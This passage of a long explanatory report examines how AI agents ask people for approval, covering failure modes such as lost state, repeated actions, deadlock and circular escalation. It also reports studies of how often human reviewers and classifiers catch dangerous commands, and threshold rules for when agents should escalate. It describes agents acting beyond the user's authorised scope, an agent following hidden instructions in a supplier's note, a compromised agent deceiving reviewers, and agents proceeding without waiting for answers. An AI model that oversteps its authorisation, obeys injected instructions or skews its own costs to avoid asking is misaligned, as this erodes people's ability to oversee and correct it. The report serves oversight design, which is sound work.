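Claude Code avoids one version of the problem by not letting subagents use the tool for asking clarifying questions. Their permission requests still reach the user, so time limits could still be mismatched there.

### Lost state

If paused work exists only in a running program's memory, it is lost when the program stops. In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, a person can take part in a team through a stand-in called UserProxyAgent. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop* warns that calling it stops the whole team until the person replies and leaves the team in "an unstable state that cannot be saved or resumed". Microsoft recommends UserProxyAgent only for short interactions, such as approving something with a click.

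Suppose a company builds its purchasing system this way, with one agent collecting quotes, one checking specifications and one calculating delivered costs. At 12:00, the agents ask the manager about the delivery limit. All three stop, although one could have continued calculating costs. At 12:30, the IT department restarts the server for an update. The manager returns from lunch at 13:05 and types "three weeks" into a window that is no longer connected to anything. The manager sees that the answer has no effect, or that the job has vanished from the list. The morning's quotes are also lost.

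The warning still applies, but AutoGen is no longer Microsoft's main product for agents. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reports that AutoGen gets no new features and that Microsoft wants customers to move to its successor. The successor can save a team's state at regular points, and Microsoft says this includes pending requests and responses. The developer has to choose where to save them. One of the three storage options keeps everything in memory and is meant for tests and demonstrations. A company that copied that option from a sample into a real system would have AutoGen's problem again.

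A blocking call can also fail when its connection closes or its server is replaced. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes earlier systems built on the Model Context Protocol, in which a tool that needed a person's answer often kept a network connection open and stayed paused in one server's memory. Intermediate machines close connections that have been idle for too long, and large companies routinely shut down and replace servers. The person's answer also had to reach the same server that sent the question. A version of the protocol from July 2026 lets the server end its reply with a request for input and continue later on any machine.

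### Repeated actions

Saving the state prevents the loss but can introduce another fault. According to LangChain's current manual, when a LangGraph step resumes after pausing for a person, the whole step runs again from its start, not from the line where it stopped. When it reaches the question again, it receives the person's answer and continues. Anything the step did before the question therefore happens twice.

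A step might reserve 500 parts at the supplier, ask the manager for approval and then pay. The first run reserves 500 parts and pauses. When the manager approves, the step restarts from the beginning and reserves another 500 before it reaches the stored "yes". The manager sees one request and one payment, and learns about the extra reservation only when the supplier calls. If the step asked two questions in sequence, it would run three times and reserve 1,500 parts.

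The same rule can attach an answer to the wrong question. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order within the step. Suppose the step asks about the delivery time only if delivery takes longer than two weeks, and then asks for approval of the order:

1. On the first run, the supplier quotes three weeks. The agent asks whether that is acceptable, and the manager answers "yes".
2. The step restarts. The supplier now quotes ten days, so the code skips the delivery question.
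3. The first question that the code reaches is now the request for approval, and it receives the first stored answer, which is "yes".

The manager has approved a 40,000-dollar order by accepting a delivery time. LangChain tells developers never to skip a question conditionally, and to put actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate step. One developer complained in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting steps this way felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". Developers can instead make the early actions harmless to repeat, for instance by first checking for an existing reservation.

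Repetition also happens outside LangGraph. Until Anthropic fixed the fault in July 2026, a Claude Code background session that stalled and restarted would rerun a turn the user had cancelled.

### Resources held during the wait

Many agents hold resources while they wait, which can block other agents. Suppose a supplier's website allows a company three open baskets at a time, and three purchasing agents each fill one and then wait for a manager's approval. A fourth agent can't open a basket to buy printer paper for 60 dollars, even though that purchase needs no approval. The supplier's site looks broken to the person who wants the paper, and the fourth agent's record doesn't mention the manager's pending approvals.

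tianpan.co's *The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes the same effect inside the software: stuck agents occupy network connections and use up part of the company's allowance of requests to other services. One unanswered question can therefore slow down agents that never needed to ask anything.

### Deadlock

A deadlock occurs when each of several parties waits for something that another holds, so none can continue. In 1971, Coffman and colleagues set out four conditions that must all be present for a deadlock to occur. The following example of two approvals is hypothetical, and the blog's story of two approvers and a 19-hour delay appears to be hypothetical too, since it names no company.

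The purchasing agent wants to order a motor and has locked the purchase record while it waits for the manager's approval. A design agent wants to release a drawing of the machine and has locked the drawing while it waits for the chief engineer. The manager won't approve the motor until the drawing is final. The chief engineer won't approve the drawing until the purchase record shows which motor the company has bought. The four conditions are all there:

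1. **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can have the purchase record, and the same goes for the drawing.
2. **Hold and wait:** each agent keeps its file locked while it waits.
3. **No preemption:** the harness can't take a file away from an agent that has locked it.
4. **Circular wait:** the order waits for the drawing, and the drawing waits for the order.

Removing any one of them ends the deadlock. For example, if the purchasing agent released the record with a note that the motor was provisional, the chief engineer could go ahead.

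Both managers have read their requests and have a good reason for leaving them open, though to an outsider they look slow. Reminders don't help, because each manager will again conclude that it is too early to approve.

Unlike programs, people can also escape a deadlock by phoning each other, so it is hard to say when software should raise an alarm. The blog proposes that the program coordinating the agents record who is waiting for whom, people included, and look for circles. To avoid false alarms, Okutomi's draft reports no deadlock as long as a person could still respond. Under that rule, the software would never report the motor and the drawing, since both agents are waiting for people who could reply at any moment. Finding such a circle on the first day seems worth an occasional false alarm, and a message telling the manager and the chief engineer about each other would probably be enough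 to break it.

The nearest documented case followed the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Each car keeps occupying its piece of road while it waits, so freeing one may require moving another first. This is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The pictures don't prove that any group of cars blocked one another in a complete circle.

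### Escalations that end at another agent

An agent can also pass on its question successfully and still never reach a person. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* tells such a story, again without naming a company, so it too is best read as a constructed example. Applied to purchasing, it goes like this:

1. The purchasing agent isn't sure whether a supplier meets the company's rules. It calls a tool named "ask a person", which opens a ticket at the procurement help desk.
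2. When the company built the tool, people read those tickets. The help desk has since added an agent that sorts them.
3. The sorting agent can't answer and forwards the ticket to an agent that specialises in purchasing policy.
4. The policy agent isn't sure either. It calls "ask a person", which opens a ticket at the help desk.

Everybody is busy, unlike in a deadlock. Each system accepts the request and reports success, so a dashboard that counts tickets created shows an escalation rate of 100%. Nobody made an obvious mistake, since the help desk wanted shorter queues and the purchasing team had tested its tool when it was new. The blog suggests measuring the share of escalations in which a person did something that left a record, such as writing a comment, which would be zero in this example.

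UiPath has a related feature that can store people's answers to escalations and use them to resolve comparable cases without asking again. Reusing answers is sensible for information such as a factory's delivery limit, which rarely changes from week to week, but it is riskier for permission. A manager who approved a 40,000-dollar order in March hasn't approved a similar one in June, and the agent may receive the stored "yes" with no indication that nobody looked at the new order.

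### Default on silence

Every system that asks people questions has a default on silence, which is what it does if no answer comes within the time allowed, even if nobody chose that behavior. It can proceed as if the person had agreed, refuse on the person's behalf, or hold the action and keep the question open.

Anthropic's coding tools have used all three. An earlier developer manual, preserved at jaan.to, states that if a program didn't answer a request within 60 seconds, Claude would assume a denial and try a different approach. In the summer of 2026, Claude Code began to answer its own multiple-choice questions after 60 seconds. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reports that three times in one day, the agent picked an option and started work while the user was still thinking. Anthropic then made waiting the default and let users set a time limit if they want one, as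 Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*.

Thariq, the engineer responsible, explained in an online discussion that questions had begun to block long jobs. Some users agreed that this was a problem. One had left the agent to do what should have been hours of work and came back to a question it had asked near the start. Thariq hadn't designed the question tool as a safety gate, but he acknowledged that some people were using it as one and that the change should have been optional. Both sides had a point, because the right default depends on what the question is about.

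Suppose an agent asks whether the headings in a supplier report should be blue or grey. Proceeding without an answer is clearly best, since the manager can change the colour in seconds and would be annoyed to find the report unfinished in the morning. It is harder to decide which questions are harmless. According to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells agent tools, the model in OpenAI's Codex can set an optional time limit when it asks a question, after which the program may settle the question without the user. A model that wrongly classifies a question as trivial can therefore also set a limit that allows the program to proceed without the user's answer.

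**An expiring price.** As in the off-switch game, the parts have a 60% chance of fitting, and buying them gains 10,000 dollars if they fit and loses 20,000 if they don't. Proceeding without an answer is worth −2,000 dollars on average, and refusing is worth 0. Suppose the manager, who can tell whether the parts fit, is in a meeting until 17:30, and the price goes up by 6,000 dollars at 17:00. Holding is then worth 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400 dollars, because the manager will still buy the parts at the higher price if they fit.

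Holding the order is better even though it misses the deadline. Proceeding would be better only if the agent were more than 77% sure that the parts fit, or more than 67% sure if the supplier would withdraw the offer at 17:00. Those thresholds are valid only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and they don't account for whether the agent has the authority to place the order. Letting the order go ahead unless the manager objects by 17:00 replaces the approval gate with a veto, which a manager in a meeting can't use.

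Refusing also carries risks. The agent might respond to the "no" by buying similar parts from the second-best supplier, in orders small enough to need no approval, even though the manager never rejected the first supplier.

Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure, Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). Holding like this works well for a single car on a quiet street, but in the San Francisco power cut, cars that stopped to wait added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and a car that loses its connection can't receive an answer, however many staff are on duty.

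Refusing to cross the intersection doesn't help, because the car stays where it was already waiting. Proceeding without confirmation could injure someone. It is better to move somewhere that waiting does less harm, and Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park. The car can do this without an answer to the original question, as long as there is a free space and it has enough confidence to reach it. A purchasing agent can sometimes do something similar by asking the supplier to hold the price until tomorrow, if the request doesn't commit the company to buy.

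### The failures compared

| Failure | Cause | What people notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous silence | The harness can't tell why no answer has come | The agent carries on as if someone had replied | Fault in Cursor, reported by DevinBaillie |
| Conflicting answers | The harness repeats a question, and two people reply | An order goes ahead although someone said no | Constructed; Okutomi's draft allows for several replies |
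| Waiting without end | The question reaches nobody, and there is no time limit | Nothing, until someone misses the result | User reports about Cursor and Anthropic's desktop app |
| Stale approval | The situation changes between the approval and the action | The invoice doesn't match what the manager approved | Constructed; LangChain advises checking again after a long pause |
| Parent gives up first | The parent's time limit is shorter than the person's response time | Two requests, and perhaps two orders, for one job | Constructed; OpenClaw sets longer limits to avoid it |
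| Lost state | The paused work exists only in a running program's memory | An answer has no effect, or a job disappears | Warning in Microsoft's AutoGen manual |
| Repeated action | A step starts again from its beginning after the pause | Duplicate reservations or records | Rule in LangChain's LangGraph manual |
| Resources held | A waiting agent keeps connections, locks or baskets | Unrelated agents slow down or fail | Constructed |
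| Deadlock | Two approvals each depend on the other | Two people seem slow, and reminders don't help | Constructed; stopped robotaxis come close |
| Circular escalation | An agent now handles a queue that people used to read | Every escalation counts as a success, but no person has acted | Constructed |

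## How reliable the person's answer is

Suppose the question about the 40,000-dollar order reaches the manager, who replies in 3 minutes, and the harness acts on the reply before the price expires. Whether the wait was worthwhile then depends on whether the manager's answer was right. If the manager approves every order, waiting for approval delays good orders without stopping any bad ones.

In the largest test so far, people stopped about one dangerous action in seven.

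### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the test in August 2026 to support making auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default in Claude Code. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

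Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the number blocked here from 937 to 943. The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked.

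Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the drop. Long sessions can't be the main problem, because even the early group approved 83% of the dangerous commands.

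The artificial setting may explain some of those approvals. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a command that would wreck a company's server does little harm in a practice environment. Working developers say they make the same distinction. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. Of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a command for this reason would be counted as having missed the danger.

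It's also unclear how many of the testers could read the commands, and people can't be expected to refuse a command they don't understand. Anthropic describes the testers as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduces.

The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To interpret the 89%, readers also need the share of harmless commands blocked by mistake, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment.

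### Approvals in ordinary use

Alongside the experiment, Anthropic published figures showing that real users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

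Users' settings are better evidence that they would rather not be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic also tried to measure harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto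 mode sessions. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. A developer who works on a live database has good reason to keep manual approval, but mistakes there can also do more harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flags in each mode. If it flags more of them in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm looks smaller there.

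Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, but manual mode obeys them, so some of the harmful actions in "manually approved" sessions may have run without any prompt. If so, part of the gap is due to permissive settings rather than how well people read prompts.

All of this evidence comes from a company justifying a change to its own product. The experiment's main result, a gap of 75 percentage points, is too large to be chance, and only severe flaws in the setting could explain all of it. But the exact figure of 13.6% probably applies to few real workplaces.

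### Evidence from outside the company

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison, a programmer who has long warned about coding agents' security, accepts its conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make the agents safe. He points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists hidden malicious instructions, and prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

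The classifier also does much worse when an action is wrong only because it goes beyond what the user wanted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine jobs such as clearing out old files. A typical request didn't say to delete only the user's own files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the study treated as authorised, and blocked 19 of the 52 that were fine. The equivalent checkers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions.

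In 132 of the 143 cases across the three products, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit. The user would have known it, so asking a person ought to help most in these cases. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limit to the request, Claude Code's classifier approved only 8% of the out-of-scope actions. They didn't test whether people would have refused the same actions at a prompt.

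Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people with no software background on actions that exceeded a request. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

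That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, and the true figure may be higher. The participants' most common "mistake" was letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed this, and many people would welcome it. Excluding that action, they refused 68%. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described its action in plain language.

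The two studies' error rates lead to opposite results in the off-switch game. With the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, asking the purchasing manager is worth 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9 thousand dollars, so the agent would do better to drop the order without asking. With the rates from Yan's study, asking is worth about 2.4 thousand dollars. Neither result is a prediction of what a real manager would do, since neither group was judging purchases or would have to account for 40,000 dollars.

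### Why people approve what they should refuse

The usual explanation for unreliable answers is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call it a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by deliberately wearing reviewers down.

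In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. These are self-reports, so the real habits are probably worse. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

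This user has a point. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. A careful user would then spend about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command they find. Most people would stop reading carefully long before that, and on most days that would be the right choice.

Fatigue doesn't explain why some testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session, unless they brought the habit from earlier work. Some people may know too little to judge. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

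A purchasing manager who compares quotes every week would notice a motor priced at twice the normal rate. After two years of approving an agent's choices, the same manager may no longer know what a motor costs. The manager can regain the context of a question in a minute or so, but can't relearn the market in that time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Some of their evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, so it is hard to say how quickly a manager would lose these skills.

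A person's confidence can be a poor guide to whether they have checked finished work correctly. In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In the cases where they missed it and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

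Participants who rated themselves more skilled in the programming language did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but Dissanayake and colleagues also found that successful participants spent more of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking.

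A skilled and alert person can still give a wrong answer if the request leaves out what matters, and in an agent-initiated call the agent decides what the person sees. An approval gate has a related weakness, because it shows the proposed action but not how the agent arrived at it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

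Hossain and colleagues showed requests of this kind to 80 volunteers in four formats, 20 per format. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
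| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last format contained no more facts than the full log, and the difference in results between those two could be due to chance. The difference between the first and last formats is much larger. With the short description, the volunteers lacked the facts and were not especially careless, and most of them used the facts when they had them. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

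The reviewer is in an even worse position if an attacker has compromised the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

People may also be more likely to miss bad requests when such requests are rare. Half of the requests in this study were bad, as were 7 of 18 in Yan's, and people who see a bad request every minute or two have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect, but dangerous requests are rare in real work, so the tester experiment is the closer match in this respect.

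### The school bus in Austin

These studies all test whether people approve things they should refuse. Agents also ask people for facts, and people can get those wrong too. In Texas, one of Waymo's remote assistants answered incorrectly when a driverless car asked about a school bus.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026:

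1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires other drivers to stop.
2. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way. It was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other cars drove past the bus.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
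6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and human drivers were at the wheel of five of them.

The Waymo car was in the right place before it sent the assistant a simple factual question about a bus with flashing lights, and the assistant wrongly answered no. No reply would have been better, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting. The NTSB has not explained the error, and nothing in its account suggests fatigue.

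All seven driverless-vehicle companies questioned by Senator Markey's office (2026) said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office notes that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can fairly easily ignore an instruction to drive into a wall, because its sensors detect the wall. In Austin, the software presumably asked because it wasn't sure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply, and the same is true of any agent when it most needs an answer.

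The assistant's mistake was only part of the problem. Austin's school district had reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant.

### Fewer and larger decisions

People look more closely at some requests than at others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan comes before the work starts, describes the whole approach in ordinary language and is easy to change. A user who disagrees with it can prevent an hour of wasted work by saying so.

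However, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found a danger in it. They may be using their judgement to choose a different design and still overlook a step that deletes the wrong files. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in permission prompts, not plans, so nobody knows how many of them users would catch in a plan. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Someone who approves a sound plan and then stops watching has no protection if the agent departs from it.

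Developers also say they check requests more carefully when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee said that if an agent asked for permission to delete something, they would first want to know why, and would then rather delete it themselves.

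These findings suggest that a company should ask people less often and about more important things, but fewer prompts may not be enough. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action saw 18 prompts and allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. A second group used a model that handled routine actions. They saw 10 prompts, including all 7 for actions that went beyond the task, and allowed 46% of those. A third group wrote rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts, and allowed 67% of the actions beyond the task that reached them.

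This may be partly due to who was in the third group and which actions they saw, since they saw a bad action only if they had chosen to be asked about that type. Yan also added some participants to that group later, without random assignment. But neither group with fewer prompts did better than the people who saw them all. The day had only 18 actions and took a few minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. The study therefore can't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who otherwise faces hundreds.

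Attention can recover for a while after something goes wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but one task with correct code seems to have been enough for people to relax.

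Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a company runs on, even though reviewers in one experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An engineer who checks a change to a live database knows that the change matters, knows the database and will be called at night if it breaks. The reviewers in the experiment had none of these advantages when the dangerous command appeared among dozens of harmless ones. The manager with the 40,000-dollar order could be in either position, depending on whether the request arrives alone or as the thirtieth that morning.

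## When an agent should ask, keep working or act alone

A manager who gets the $40,000 order as the thirtieth request of the morning may approve it without reading it. Asking less often would help, but agents would then need a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose a grade of steel for a part. A wrong choice costs the company 100 dollars to put right, and the time the manager needs to answer a question is worth 10 dollars. If the agent is right with probability p, choosing alone costs (1 − p) × 100 dollars on average. Asking costs 10 dollars, provided the manager always answers correctly. Asking is therefore cheaper if (1 − p) × 100 is more than 10, which means that p is below 0.90. In general, the agent should ask when

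p < 1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

Their cost of asking covers only the person's labour, but a wait also delays the purchase. If the manager is in meetings for three hours and each hour of delay costs 10 dollars, asking costs 10 + 30 = 40 dollars. The threshold falls to 1 − 40/100 = 0.60. An agent that is 80% sure should ask if the manager is free, but choose alone if the manager is in meetings. With a delay cost of 90 dollars, the threshold reaches zero and the agent should never ask, even if it is guessing.

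The agent should use the delay it expects for this particular question, which may last overnight even if the manager usually answers in minutes. Asking costs less if the agent can keep working while it waits. If it has two hours of work that doesn't depend on the answer, a three-hour wait delays the purchase by only one hour, so asking costs 20 dollars and the threshold is 0.80.

People make mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the rule for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one, which may also be wrong. The algebra is the same for a person. If the manager is right with probability q, the agent should ask when

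p < q − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

A manager who is right 95% of the time lowers the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.85 and 0.55.

Shaikh also lets the agent collect more evidence before deciding. Suppose it is 80% sure and the manager is in meetings, so choosing alone costs 20 dollars on average and asking costs 40. For 2 dollars, the agent can look up an old drawing that shows whether its choice is right. In 80% of cases the drawing confirms the choice, and in the other 20% the agent asks the manager. The average cost is 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10 dollars, half the cost of choosing alone. The agent can't expect the drawing to make it more confident on average, but the drawing shows which cases are worth asking about.

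### When a slow person is a poor reason to act alone

Under the threshold rule, an agent should decide more for itself when the person is harder to reach. This is sensible when a wrong choice would cost 100 dollars to correct, but it can be dangerous when the stakes are higher.

The rule uses the average cost of an error, so a rare disaster can change the result greatly. Suppose one wrong grade of steel in a thousand destroys a machine worth a million dollars. The average cost of an error rises from 100 to about 1,100 dollars, and the thresholds become 0.99 for a manager who is free and 0.96 for one in meetings, so the three-hour wait barely changes the threshold. An agent that has only seen 100-dollar mistakes would still use 0.60 for the manager in meetings. Waiting also usually leaves the company free to choose later, which an irreversible action does not. If the error could injure someone,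 most people would refuse to weigh it against a manager's time at all.

Poor calibration is another problem. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it estimates an 80% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that larger biases cost more. Delay can make a previously harmless bias harmful. Suppose the agent estimates 80% but is right only 40% of the time. It still asks when the threshold is 0.90, but if delay lowers the threshold to 0.60, it acts without asking, at an average cost of $60 when asking would have cost $40.

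An agent that sets its own costs can justify almost any choice. If it puts the delay at 60 dollars instead of 30, the threshold drops to 0.30. Training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly push its estimates in that direction, even if the agent has no bad motive. The agent also influences the real cost of delay, because it decides when to ask. If it asks at 16:55 about a price that expires at 17:00, waiting is expensive, but it might have been able to ask at 14:00. The company should therefore specify the costs in settings that the model can't change.

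The rule also can't replace permission. An agent that is 99% sure the manager would approve the $40,000 order still doesn't have the manager's approval. A company could use the rule for small, reversible choices and keep approval gates for the rest, however long the manager takes to answer.

### The thresholds that models use

Researchers can measure the threshold implied by a language model's behaviour, even though nobody writes this formula into the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models from four families. They used records of real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the human's decision, then chose either to act on its prediction or to escalate to a person. Most prompts included a hint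 about how reliable the prediction was likely to be, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

Every model escalated less when the hint stated a higher accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line for each model to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so on the fitted line those two would escalate more than half of decisions even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Models from the same family differed widely, with GPT-5-nano's threshold at 91%. A threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as asking, and 91% is right if it costs about eleven times as much. These prompts didn't mention costs, so a company that swapped one model for another could change how it weighs errors against asking without noticing.

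The researchers removed the hint and worked backwards from how often each model escalated to the accuracy its behaviour implied. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this implied accuracy was higher than the model's true accuracy. The method assumes that a model uses the same threshold with and without a hint. Averages can also hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

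The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds of two models. They told each model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, gave it more room to reason before answering, or did both. At that ratio, the right threshold is 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice at that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
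| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved little without both changes, while GPT-5-mini improved with each of them. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. Qwen then made the choice with the lower expected cost every time when the costs had their original wording, even on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%, or to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. The training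 taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy, which limits its use because agents rarely get such a hint at work.

Each test was a single yes-or-no decision with known costs and no delay, which is far simpler than a purchase. The models tested are also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

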